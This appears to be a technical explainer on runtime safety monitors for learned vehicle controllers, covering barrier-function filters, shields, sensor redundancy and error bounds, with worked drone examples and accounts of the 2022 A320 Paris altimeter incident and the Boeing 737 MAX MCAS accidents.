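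Some switches are unnecessary because the calculated recoverable set is smaller than the real one. Verification software often encloses a vehicle's possible paths in simple shapes that are slightly too large, and these errors build up. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes software that corrects this during operation. After each switch, the software examines the state that the rejected command would have led to. If it can prove that the fallback works from there, it adds the state to the recoverable set and allows the command next time. If it can't, it looks for a short series of commands that would lead back into the set and adds this series to the fallback as a patch.

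### Filtering with a barrier function

A filter needs a number that shows how far the vehicle is from its limit. This number is the control barrier function, h. It is positive inside the safety envelope, zero at the edge and negative outside. For a drone with a floor at 40 metres, h can simply be the altitude minus 40. The filter then accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a constant that the designer chooses. The closer the drone gets to the floor, the more slowly it may approach it. At the floor itself, h is zero, so the condition allows no further descent.

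Suppose the drone is at 60 metres and γ is 0.5 per second. Then h is 20 and may fall by no more than 10 metres per second. If the network outputs a descent command of 15 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 10. At 50 metres the maximum is 5 metres per second, and at 44 metres it is 2. A drone that always descends as fast as the filter allows halves its distance to the floor about every 1.4 seconds and never reaches it. If something pushes the drone down to 36 metres, h is −4 and the filter requires a climb of at least 2 metres per second.

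When a command has several parts, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find which of the commands that meet the condition is closest to the request, usually by minimising the squared difference. Suppose the drone is 20 metres above a floor that follows rising ground, and the ground gains 1 metre for every 2 metres of forward flight. The network requests 20 metres per second forwards and 5 downwards. The forward flight brings the floor 10 metres per second closer and the descent adds 5, for a total of 15, when only 10 are allowed. The nearest acceptable command is 18 metres per second forwards and 1 downwards. Removing the whole descent would also meet the limit, but it would change the request more.

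The value of γ determines how early the filter intervenes. With γ at 0.1, the drone at 60 metres may descend at only 2 metres per second. With γ at 2, the drone can keep descending at 15 metres per second until it reaches 47.5 metres, but it must then slow down at 30 metres per second squared, six times what its motors can achieve. The filter must also recalculate the permitted speed often enough, because with γ at 0.5, a drone that held each permitted speed for more than two seconds would pass through the floor.

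The example also assumes that the drone can change its rate of descent instantly. At 100 metres, the same filter would allow a descent at 30 metres per second. With braking at 5 metres per second squared, the drone would need 90 metres to stop but has only 60. If the command is really an acceleration, altitude alone is not a suitable barrier function, because an acceleration doesn't change the rate of descent until a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues therefore include the speed. For this drone, with altitude z and rate of descent v, their formula becomes

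h = 10(z − 40) − v²

This h is zero exactly when full braking would stop the drone at 40 metres. With γ still at 0.5, a drone at 60 metres that is sinking at 5 metres per second may keep speeding up slightly. At 10 metres per second, it has to decelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. At 14.1 metres per second, it has to brake fully. A switch would instead go straight from no intervention to full braking.

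### Building a shield

A shield suits a controller that chooses from a short list of actions. The designer divides the possible situations into a finite number of states and then repeatedly removes the states where no action avoids danger.

Suppose a drone can be at one of six height levels, and level 0 is below its limit. It sinks by 0 to 3 levels per step. At each step it can reduce this rate by one, keep it or increase it by one, and then it sinks at the new rate.

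The first round removes every state from which all the actions lead to level 0 or below. At level 1 with a sink rate of 2, for example, even slowing down to 1 takes the drone to level 0. The second round removes every state from which all the actions lead either to level 0 or below or to a state removed in the first round. At level 3 with a sink rate of 3, for example, slowing down takes the drone to level 1 at a rate of 2, which the first round removed. A third round removes nothing more.

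| Height level | Sink rate 0 | Sink rate 1 | Sink rate 2 | Sink rate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed in round 2 |
| 2 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed in round 1 |
| 1 | Kept | Kept | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 1 |

For each remaining state, the shield lists the actions that lead to another remaining state. At level 4 with a sink rate of 2, the drone may slow down or keep its rate, but not speed up. At level 3 with the same rate, it has to slow down. The controller can choose any action on the list, and the list is never empty, because the procedure has removed every state without an acceptable action.

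*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats this decision as a game against the environment. A state counts as safe only if some action leads to another safe state whatever the environment does next. One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Once the inlet valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres per second may flow in. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is itself safe, but opening the valve then could fill the tank to the brim before the valve can close.

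The shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions before each choice, or it can correct the choice afterwards. In the second case, the controller may also rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked one that is safe.

Computing these shields took at most two seconds, but the problems were small, and the number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables. With ten intervals for each variable, height and speed give 100 states. The F-16 model of Mehmood and colleagues has 16 variables for each aircraft, which would give ten million billion states per aircraft.

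### What each method needs and how it fails

| | Switching | Filtering | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Predicts the next state and the fallback's path | Predicts how each command changes h | Lists everything the environment may do, in coarse steps |
| Fallback | Tested beforehand, or checked during operation in Black-Box Simplex | None, but every state needs an acceptable command | None, but every remaining state needs an acceptable action |
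| Computing during operation | One comparison or a simulation | An optimisation at every step | Looking up a list |
| Characteristic problem | Chatter | No command meets all the conditions | Too many states to calculate |

When a filter enforces more than one limit, there may be no acceptable command. Suppose the floor limits the drone at 60 metres to a descent of 10 metres per second, while an aircraft approaching from above requires it to descend at 12 or faster. No command can meet both limits. Limited motor power can cause the same problem even with a single limit. The designer therefore has to show that the condition keeps the vehicle inside the envelope and that, at every point inside it, some available command meets the condition. Hobbs and colleagues regard finding a large region with these properties as the main difficulty of the method.

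Switching systems with several fallbacks have a similar problem. An integrated system can look for one manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and other aircraft, but it is expensive to develop. A modular system deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may cross a less important boundary to do so, for example by flying the aircraft out of its permitted area to avoid the ground.

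A shield can also rule out every action if its model is too cautious. If a gust could push the drone in the grid down one level at every step, and the drone could not climb, the procedure would remove every state. The designer would then have to give the drone a climb action or justify a less pessimistic assumption about the wind.

A wrong model is more serious because nothing signals that the guarantee has stopped applying. Suppose the drone with the 40-metre floor and γ at 0.5 has an accurate altimeter but flies through a steady downdraught of 3 metres per second that its filter does not account for. If the network keeps requesting a steep descent, the drone sinks through the floor and settles at 34 metres, because only at that height does the filter require a climb of 3 metres per second, which cancels the downdraught.

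The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so they offer no protection once that happens. Black-Box Simplex has the same weakness, because its monitor has tested the stored sequence on the same model as the sequence it rejects. Mehmood and colleagues accept this because conventional control theory also needs an accurate model. Their monitor can account for disturbances up to a known maximum size by calculating every state that might follow, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots. A larger disturbance still invalidates the result.

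### Training with and without a filter

Developers often train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. A shield or filter can make this training safer. In a simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car learning to drive around a block never crashed with the shield, and it learned faster. Without the shield, it was still crashing at the end of training.

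However, the controller may never learn to avoid the dangerous actions itself. When the shield replaces an action, the developer must choose what reward to give the rejected one. If it gets the replacement's reward, the controller has no reason to stop proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this, because the shield stays on after training. If the rejected action gets a penalty instead, the controller learns to avoid it, though they found no guarantee that the controller will avoid every action the shield would reject. In one of their grid tests, the penalties also led the controller to take a longer route than necessary.

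Phan and colleagues measured how much a controller can come to rely on such protection. They trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum with two standard learning algorithms. In one version, a safe command replaced each unsafe one, and the network learned only from the replacement. In the other, the network was penalized heavily for proposing an unsafe command, and safe commands then ended the attempt. After a million training steps, they ran every network from the same 1,000 starting positions and stopped each run at the first unsafe command.

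The networks that had learned from replacements gave an unsafe command in all 1,000 runs, on average after about 15 of 500 steps, while those that had received penalties never did. Random safe replacements produced the same failure, so it did not depend on a particular backup controller. These results don't contradict those of Alshiekh and colleagues, who tested their shielded controllers with the shield still on. They come from one simple simulated system, so they show that strong reliance is possible, but not how common it is.

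Neural Simplex uses penalties to retrain the network while the fallback is in control. The network keeps proposing commands, which are simulated instead of carried out. After about 71,000 such updates, the rover's network running on its own would have triggered the fallback in 8 of 1,000 runs instead of 100, and it reached its target in 970 runs instead of 865. Three million more steps of ordinary training improved the network less.

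This choice matters more in newer designs for robots that improve themselves. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a robot's proposed actions pass through a safety layer and the outcomes are used in later training. If the record contains only the corrected actions, the robot may learn the same way as the networks that failed in all 1,000 runs.

A controller trained like this depends heavily on its filter. If a wrong altimeter reading causes the filter to allow a dangerous descent, the network may never have learned to avoid it.

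## What ground truth does a limit need?

A minimum-altitude floor protects a drone only if the measured height matches the ground truth, which is the drone's real height above the ground. The monitor must therefore measure the right quantity from the right reference, with a reliable error bound and a data source that does not fail for the same reason as the controller.

### The right quantity

Designers sometimes put a limit on what is easy to measure instead of on what causes the harm. A small fixed-wing drone stalls when air flows over its wings too slowly. Suppose it needs an airspeed of at least 18 metres per second, but its monitor uses satellite navigation, which measures ground speed. With a tailwind of 10 metres per second, a ground speed of 25 means an airspeed of 15. The monitor calculates a margin of 7 metres per second while the drone is already stalling. A more accurate satellite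 receiver would not help, because the ground speed reading is correct.

The artificial pancreas has a similar problem. Its limit is on blood glucose, but the usual sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, where the level lags blood glucose by several minutes. If blood glucose falls by 2 milligrams per decilitre per minute and the lag is ten minutes, the sensor shows 90 when blood glucose is already at 70, a common threshold for low blood sugar.

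### The right reference

Height is always a distance from something. A radio altimeter measures height above whatever is directly below it by timing the reflection of a radio wave. It needs no map, but it gives no warning of a hill ahead. A satellite receiver calculates height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, which can be up to about 100 metres above or below sea level, so software has to convert the result.

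A barometric altimeter measures air pressure, which falls with height. It compares this pressure with a reference pressure that the pilot enters, known as the altimeter setting, and converts the difference into feet. Near sea level, one hectopascal (hPa) corresponds to about 28 feet. Aviation uses three settings:

| Setting | Reference pressure | What the altimeter shows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1013.25 hPa everywhere | Flight level |
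| QNH | Current local pressure, converted to sea level | Altitude above sea level |
| QFE | Current pressure at the airfield | Height above the airfield |

On most days the standard altimeter setting gives the wrong altitude. When the sea-level pressure is 1001 hPa, it makes an altimeter read about 340 feet too high. Aircraft still use it in cruise because they all have the same error, so two aircraft in the same area whose altimeters read 1,000 feet apart are about 1,000 feet apart. But the error does affect clearance above the ground, and an altimeter that reads too high can let an aircraft fly into a hill.

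Many small drones set their barometric height to zero at take-off. If such a drone takes off in a valley and flies over ground 25 metres higher, a reading of 40 metres means it is only 15 metres above the ground. A 30-metre minimum-height limit based on this reading would not trigger, even though every component works.

### An A320 with the wrong pressure setting

On 23 May 2022, an Airbus A320 with 178 people on board came within 6 feet of the ground, almost a nautical mile short of the runway at Paris-Charles de Gaulle. According to BEA's *Serious incident to the AIRBUS A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), the final report of France's air accident investigators, the incident began when a controller gave the crew a QNH of 1011 hPa instead of the correct 1001.

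The runway's usual radio guidance was out of service, so the crew flew an approach that uses satellites for horizontal guidance and air pressure for vertical guidance. The extra 10 hPa made the altimeters read about 280 feet (85 metres) too high, so the autopilot flew a path parallel to the published one but lower by that amount. About three nautical miles from the runway, the altimeters showed 1,395 feet above sea level. The aircraft was actually at 1,123 feet, which was 837 feet above the ground.

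Heavy rain hid the ground, and the controllers had forgotten to turn on the approach lights. The pilots had a fixed limit: at a decision altitude of 802 feet above sea level, they had to climb away unless they could see the runway. They told investigators that they followed this rule. But their altimeters were set incorrectly. When the altimeters showed 811 feet, the aircraft was only 122 feet above the ground, rather than the roughly 400 feet it would have been with the correct setting. It sank another 70 feet in six seconds before the captain pulled up, and 46 more before it started to climb.

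The crew then flew a second approach with the same wrong setting. This time they saw the ground from more than 600 feet up and corrected their path by eye. The captain thought the flight had been uneventful until his chief pilot phoned two days later to say the authorities had opened an investigation.

The crew had several ways to check their altitude, but most of them depended on the wrong setting:

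| Check | Height it used | Affected by the wrong setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two pilots' altimeters | Barometric | Yes | They agreed |
| Indicator of deviation from the descent path | Barometric | Yes | It stayed centred |
| Altitude against distance, every nautical mile | Barometric | Yes | The values matched the chart |
| Radio altimeter display | Radio | No | It showed the real height |
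| Warning system on board | Mainly radio | No | No alert |
| Warning system in the control tower | Transponder pressure, corrected with the weather service's QNH | No | Alert at 239 feet above the ground |

The deviation indicator could not show the error because the aircraft's computer used the same barometric altitude to construct the path and to measure the aircraft's distance from it. Comparing the three altimeter systems would not have revealed the error either, because the crew had entered the same wrong number in all of them.

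The radio altimeters gave the correct height, but no limit depended on them. The aircraft manual told pilots to keep checking the radio height during the approach but gave no value at which they had to act. The pilots remembered hearing only the spoken height announcements at 2,500 and 1,000 feet, although the warning computers produced all the announcements in later bench tests.

### Why the independent warnings came too late

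The basic onboard warnings respond to events such as a very fast descent, or terrain coming closer while the landing gear is up. None of them applied to the A320, which was descending at a normal rate and was ready to land. Another function compared the aircraft's height with the minimum expected at that distance from the runway. This function stops operating near the runway to prevent false alarms, because every landing ends close to the ground.

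The system's manufacturer estimated that the protection on this aircraft ended 1.9 nautical miles before the runway. The A320 was too high to trigger an alert before that point and could not trigger one after it. An alert would have required an error of 23 hPa. The software dated from 1998. A 2003 version with satellite positioning would have given an alert at 200 feet, 15 seconds before the aircraft reached its lowest point.

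The control tower's system predicts an aircraft's path 34 seconds ahead and alerts if clearance will fall below 300 feet. On final approach, it alerts only if the aircraft is also below a sloping line, because otherwise every landing would set it off. The A320's path ran almost along this line, and the system received its altitude in steps of 100 feet, so small errors had a large effect on when the alert came. On the second approach, which followed nearly the same path, it came at 842 feet, compared with 239 feet on the first.

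A controller radioed the crew nine seconds after the first alert, but he asked whether they were okay and could see the runway instead of telling them to check their altitude. The crew did not hear him. The BEA concluded that both warning systems had worked as designed.

Making the tower system more sensitive was also difficult. A new configuration would have given the first alert about 30 seconds earlier, at 665 feet. France's air navigation service introduced it in April 2023 but withdrew it within months, after hot weather, low pressure and the 100-foot steps together made aircraft appear much lower than they were. An independent measurement is therefore not enough if the designer has to suppress its alerts where the danger occurs.

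Air traffic services in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use a more direct check. They compare the local QNH with the altimeter setting that large aircraft in Europe must transmit. The Paris system received the setting but did not process it.

### Protection levels and alert limits

The A320's altimeters showed an altitude but not how wrong it might be. The operating procedure allowed a difference of 100 feet between altimeters, but this limited only their disagreement, not their error. French records for 2020 to 2022 contain 146 wrong pressure settings during approaches, according to the BEA. In 36 per cent of them the setting was wrong by exactly 10 hPa, usually because of one mistaken digit, and in another 36 per cent the crew had left the altimeter at the standard pressure. An error bound based on the accuracy of the instruments would not cover any of these wrong settings.

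An aircraft's satellite navigation receiver calculates an error bound, called the protection level, along with its position. It derives this bound from the expected signal errors and the arrangement of the satellites. The position error should almost never exceed the protection level; in a precision approach, the probability is about one in ten million. Each operation also has an alert limit, which is the largest position error allowed for that operation. The receiver can't calculate its actual error without the true position, but it can compare the protection level with the alert limit and withdraw the service when the protection level is larger.

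Coordinates, a magazine about satellite positioning, gives alert limits of 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically for LPV-200, a satellite approach that can guide an aircraft down to 200 feet. If the vertical errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the vertical protection level is 5.33 standard deviations, or about 27 metres. This is below the limit, so the approach may continue. If a satellite drops out of view and the standard deviation rises to 7 metres, the protection level rises to 37 metres, which is above the limit, and the receiver withdraws the service. The crew could still use an approach that ends at 250 feet, which has a vertical limit of 50 metres.

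The actual error can be small or large in each case:

| Actual error | Protection level | Alert limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 27 m | 35 m | The aircraft continues safely |
| 2 m | 37 m | 35 m | The receiver withdraws a position that was accurate |
| 30 m | 27 m | 35 m | The bound is wrong, but the error is still tolerable |
| 40 m | 27 m | 35 m | The aircraft continues with a dangerous error |

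The second row is a drawback of the method, and the system has to make the fourth extremely rare. Satellite-based augmentation systems (SBAS) monitor navigation satellites from the ground and broadcast corrections. *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, by Renazé, Bourga and colleagues, explains that these systems count an error as out of tolerance as soon as it exceeds the protection level. They must therefore warn the user in the third row too, although the error has not reached the alert limit.

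The warning also has to arrive in time. Near the ground, these systems have six seconds to give it, during which an aircraft descending like the A320 loses about 70 feet. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) allows five minutes for en-route flight, where the required horizontal accuracy is only 3.7 kilometres. In five minutes, the same aircraft would lose more than 3,500 feet at that rate. A position source good enough for cruising can therefore be useless for a minimum-altitude floor, even if its average error is the same.

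The same comparison works for the drone's floor. Its 39-metre trigger height allowed for an altitude error of up to 8 metres, so 8 metres is the alert limit. If the protection level rises to 12 metres, the trigger height no longer guarantees the required clearance, and the monitor has to start the fallback action or widen the margin.

A protection level covers only the faults that its designers included in the calculation, and it usually assumes that nobody is falsifying the signals. It also covers only its own measurement. The A320 in Paris was not equipped for an LPV approach. On such an approach, a wrong QNH would not have affected the descent path, but the altimeter would still have read too high, and the crew would have reached their decision altitude too late. The confidence score that many neural networks attach to an estimate is a protection level only if somebody has established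 how often the true value falls outside the stated range in the vehicle's operating conditions.

### How many sensors does a limit need?

Extra sensors can protect against a fault that no error bound covers. Suppose a drone has two altimeters, one of which may be faulty and give any value. If one reads 45 metres and the other 20, the monitor can detect a fault, but it can't determine which altimeter is faulty or whether the drone is at 45 metres or 20.

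A third altimeter reads 21 metres. If at most one of the three is faulty, the reading of 45 must be wrong, because otherwise both of the others would be. The monitor can use the middle reading, here 21 metres, without working out which altimeter has failed. As long as two altimeters are sound, the middle reading equals one of theirs or lies between them, whatever the third one shows, so its error can't exceed the larger of their two errors.

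This fails if two of the three altimeters are faulty, because both could read 45 and outvote the correct one. The drone would then need five. In general, if q sensors may give arbitrary values, a monitor needs 2q + 1 sensors to identify the true value. With only 2q, half could agree on one height and half on another, and either half could be faulty. With one more, at least q + 1 sensors report the true value and at most q report a false one. If a faulty sensor always switches itself off, q + 1 sensors are enough, because at least one stays on and any reading still available is correct.

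A monitor that enforces only a floor can also work with fewer altimeters. If it has two and one may be faulty, it can always act on the lower reading. This is safe because the working altimeter would trigger the climb by itself, but an altimeter that wrongly reads low will cause needless climbs. This method fails if the drone also has a ceiling. If the ceiling is at 120 metres and the altimeters read 130 and 20, one reading requires a descent and the other a climb, and the wrong choice could be fatal.

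### Knowing which side of the boundary the system is on

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, the 2026 preprint on learned control of mobile-phone networks, proves that a monitor only needs enough information to tell which side of the safety boundary the system is on. A vehicle's state includes many quantities besides height, but the monitor doesn't need the many sensors it would take to protect them all.

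To test this for q faulty sensors, the designer removes any 2q sensors and asks which differences between states the remaining ones could never reveal. Let d be such a difference, and let H be the matrix that calculates the safety-relevant quantities from the state. The condition is

Hd = 0

for every such d and for every choice of 2q sensors. In words, whatever the remaining sensors can't determine must not matter to the limit. If the limit depends on the complete state, the condition becomes the usual one, that the remaining sensors must determine everything. With several sensors that all measure one quantity, this is again the 2q + 1 rule.

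Suppose a drone has three altimeters that measure height above sea level and one receiver for horizontal position, and one of these four sensors may be faulty. The designer therefore has to consider the loss of any two. If the receiver and one altimeter are lost, the remaining altimeters still give the height but not the position. That is enough for a flat floor, which doesn't depend on position. A floor that follows the terrain does depend on position, because the ground height varies, so Hd is not zero. For that floor, the drone would need three position receivers instead of one.

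The preprint tests the condition on a simulated network of six radio cells with eight measurements. The number of corrupted measurements the monitor could tolerate depended on what the limit applied to. It could tolerate one if every cell had to stay below its overload limit, two if the limit applied to only one cell, and three if it applied to the total load. With a limit on three alternating cells, it could again tolerate only one.

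Sensors that are known to be trustworthy relax the requirement further, because the designer then only has to consider faults in the others. If the trusted sensors are enough to determine the state, all the others can be wrong at once. In the simulated network, adding a third trusted counter achieved this and raised the number of corrupted measurements that could be tolerated from two to six. For the flat floor, one altimeter that is certain to be right would be enough. That certainty is hard to justify, since in Paris each altimeter system worked correctly and still showed the wrong altitude.

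The result applies to linear models with no measurement noise, and to monitors that intervene only once the system has left its trigger region. With noise, a system that fails the condition still can't have the guarantee, and the guarantee for one that meets it has some probability of error. A claim that a monitor tolerates three faulty sensors also means little without the underlying margin. In the preprint, a model error of a fraction of a per cent changed the number of tolerable faults by a factor of three, but changed the margin by only about one per cent.

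### Common-cause failure

Adding sensors helps much less if they can fail together. Suppose each of two altimeters gives a dangerous reading on one flight in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both give dangerous readings on one flight in a million. If 5 per cent of the faults come from a cause that affects both, such as ice or a wrong setting, both fail on about one flight in 20,000, or 50 times as often. A third altimeter of the same kind would barely improve this, because the shared cause would affect it too.

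A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables both the controller and the safeguard meant to catch its errors. For the drone in fog, the camera images mislead the network, so the altimeter must not depend on anything that fog also affects. A laser altimeter would be a poor choice because fog scatters its light, while radio waves pass through fog much better. A barometric altimeter is unaffected by fog, but it needs a correct pressure setting and a map of the ground. The designer therefore has to trace each measurement to its source and look for anything it shares with the controller, including power supplies, antennas, databases and numbers that a person enters.

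Learned systems add less visible connections between components. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews learned models that predict what will happen after an action. Some designs use one model both to predict the future and to choose or score actions. The review lists common-mode failure, another name for the same problem, as a risk of these designs, because the parts share data and internal representations. In its hypothetical example, a robot's internal model loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, so it predicts a clear path and the planner chooses that path. If the monitor used the same prediction, it would approve the path too. A separate network for the monitor would not be enough if both networks had learned from data in which such obstacles were missing.

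### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved a fixed rule and no learned component. When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large with the flaps up and the autopilot off, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

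On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, MCAS used a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, one sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the other showed about 15. In both cases MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to a stall. The pilots could counter it with the trim switches on their control columns, but it could activate again five seconds after they stopped. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. The two accidents killed 346 people.

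Angle of attack was the right quantity for the rule, but MCAS had no bound on the error in the sensor reading and did not compare it with the second sensor's. Boeing's safety analysis relied on the pilots to recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and stop it within seconds. But the false reading that started this dangerous movement also set off a continuous stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, which made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening.

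The FAA allowed the redesigned aircraft to return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the tail beyond the point where pilots can still hold the nose up with the control column. The last two changes limit the damage even if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

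The comparison shows that one sensor is faulty but not which one, so MCAS has to stop. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. European regulators also asked Boeing to develop a third, calculated value for the angle of attack, which could help identify the faulty sensor. The drone in fog has no pilot to take over, so it needs a third independent height measurement or a fallback action that doesn't require a height measurement.

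## How can a limit allow for errors in what it measures?

The filter that protects the 40-metre floor needs the drone's height, but it has only an estimate. The estimate and a bound on its error define an uncertainty set, which contains every height the drone could really be at. If the estimate is 60 metres and the error is at most 8 metres, the set runs from 52 to 68 metres. The filter should permit only commands that are safe at every height in the set.

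With γ at 0.5 per second, as before, a drone may descend at up to 14 metres per second at 68 metres, but only 6 at 52 metres. The filter can't distinguish these altitudes, so it must apply the lower limit. With an error bound of 30 metres, the drone could be as low as 30 metres, which is 10 metres below its floor. The barrier condition then requires a climb of at least 5 metres per second, even though the drone could be at 90 metres.

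| Error bound | Lowest possible height | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 60 m | Descent at up to 10 m/s |
| 8 m | 52 m | Descent at up to 6 m/s |
| 20 m | 40 m | Level flight or a climb |
| 30 m | 30 m | Only a climb of 5 m/s or more |

The last demand can sometimes be relaxed. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, point out that a drone that started above its floor and whose filter has worked correctly since can't be below the floor now. The set of possible heights then shrinks to 40–90 metres, and the filter only has to forbid a descent. However, if a downdraught has pushed the drone down to 30 metres, the filter has ruled out the true height and will let the drone hover there, whereas the stricter rule would have brought it back up.

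### Measurement-robust barrier functions

When only the height is uncertain, the lowest possible height is always the worst case. The check becomes harder when the speed is uncertain too. Suppose the drone is sinking at 10 metres per second at an estimated 60 metres, and the filter controls its acceleration. With exact measurements, the barrier function that includes speed requires the drone to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the real height may be 8 metres lower, the requirement rises to 4.5. If the speed may also be wrong by 1 metre per second, the requirement slightly exceeds 5, the most the motors can produce.

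Searching through every combination at every step can take too long. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, instead test the command once, at the estimated state, and add a margin for the error:

dh/dt ≥ −γh + ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|)

Here ε is the error bound and u is the command. L₁, L₂ and L₃ describe how quickly the terms of the barrier condition can change with the state. L₁ covers the part of dh/dt that doesn't depend on the command, L₂ covers γh, and L₃ covers the effect of the command.

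For the 40-metre floor, L₁ and L₃ are zero because a given descent command has the same effect at every height. L₂ is 0.5 because γh changes by 0.5 for every metre of height. An error bound of 8 metres therefore adds a margin of 4 metres per second, which reduces the permitted descent from 10 to 6 metres per second, as in the direct calculation. On a vehicle whose response to a command depends on its state, L₃ is not zero, and a stronger command needs a larger margin because its effect is less certain.

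The proof assumes that the designer knows the three constants, the error bound and how the vehicle moves. It also assumes that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state, so it does not cover the drone whose readings are the same at 5 metres as at 50.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. When they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch angle, an ordinary barrier filter let the vehicle leave its safe region, but the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. They then estimated the vehicle's position and pitch from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled examples, and got the same result. In this second test, the estimation error in the robust filter's run reached 0.201, slightly above the filter's bound of 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run, although the vehicle stayed safe.

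The same mathematics gives the largest error that the method can tolerate in each state, so developers can use it to decide where to collect training images. In the error model that Dean and colleagues use, part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training images, so halving that part takes four times as many. Developers should collect the most images where the tolerance is smallest, which is not necessarily where the vehicle spends most of its time.

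### When no command is safe for every possible state

Climbing helps satisfy a floor at every height, so if the drone can climb fast enough, some command always meets the condition. With a second limit on the other side, there may be no such command. Suppose the drone also has a ceiling at 120 metres, its estimated height is 80 metres, and the error bound is 45 metres. It could be at 35 metres, where the floor requires a climb of at least 2.5 metres per second, or at 125 metres, where the ceiling requires a descent of at least 2.5 metres per second.

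Dean and colleagues note that programmers often keep the software from failing in such cases by letting it violate the condition at a heavy penalty. The filter then always outputs a command, but that command may be unsafe.

Nanayakkara and colleagues show that a filter can also steer a system into this situation. In one simulation, the system had to stay out of a forbidden region, and the measurement of each of its two state variables could be wrong by up to 0.5. The filter chose a safe command whenever one existed, but from several starting points the system still reached states where none did, because a command that is safe now can leave no safe command later. At this level of uncertainty, no measurement-robust barrier function exists for the system.

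One remedy is to add further barrier functions, which keep the system where pushing the control in one direction always increases safety. Similarly, if a drone waits until it is close to a tree, and its position error is so large that the tree could be on either side, turning either way could cause a collision. If it commits to passing on the left while it is still far away, turning left remains the safe direction throughout. The additional barriers guarantee a safe command whatever the size of the error, but they shrink the region in which the system may operate. The proofs also assume that the control can be arbitrarily strong, whereas a drone that can climb at no more than 3 metres per second can't follow a command to climb at 5.

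### Bounding the error of a camera under attack

All of these filters need an error bound. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) calculate one during operation for a neural network that estimates a vehicle's position from images. They assume that an attacker can change each number in the image by at most a fixed amount. Verification software then calculates guaranteed limits on the network's output across all the images that could result. Adding the network's ordinary error, which the developer measures after training, to these limits gives the uncertainty set.

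The filter then uses a table that the designer computed beforehand with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The table gives each state a value, which is zero or positive if the vehicle can stay safe from that state despite the worst disturbances of an assumed size. The filter accepts a command if the value would stay at or above zero from every state in the uncertainty set. Otherwise, it chooses the command with the highest minimum value across those states.

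In a simulation, an aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second along a runway whose edges were 10 metres from the centreline. The attack steered the aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but not when GUARDIAN was running. Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 paths that the aircraft could have taken given its camera images, and all of them stayed on the runway. Each calculation took about 0.032 seconds, within the control interval of 0.1 seconds.

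For about three metres of the journey, the uncertainty set extended beyond the edge of the runway. The filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, which moved every possible position away from that edge. Rober and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the aircraft safe if it was already safe and one direction of control is safe for every possible state near the limit. The second condition fails when the uncertainty set is so wide that it reaches both edges.

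An error bound calculated during operation can also vary from place to place. In another test, a vehicle found its position by measuring its distance to four landmarks. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the same attack caused larger errors in some areas, and the filter kept the vehicle further from its limits in those areas. A fixed bound would have to be large enough for the worst area, even when the vehicle was elsewhere.

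Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with three earlier filters on a simple simulated system:

- The measurement-robust filter of Dean and colleagues was more cautious than GUARDIAN. When the measurement error doubled, it could no longer find an acceptable command.
- The filter from Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, can be designed without knowing the size of the error. It was equally cautious at both limits, although the measurements were much worse near one of them, and under large errors it guarantees only an enlarged version of the safe region.
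- The filter in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts its caution during operation. It crossed the lower limit.

The comparison favours GUARDIAN because its developers chose the test and the other three filters were not designed to resist attacks. GUARDIAN's table grows exponentially with the number of state variables, its proof covers one control input at a time, and its bound is no longer guaranteed if an attacker changes the image by more than the assumed amount.

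### Hazards outside the field of view

A bound on the position error doesn't cover an obstacle that the sensor has missed. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) therefore treats missed detections separately, using the probability that a new measurement reveals a hazard at a given position relative to the robot.

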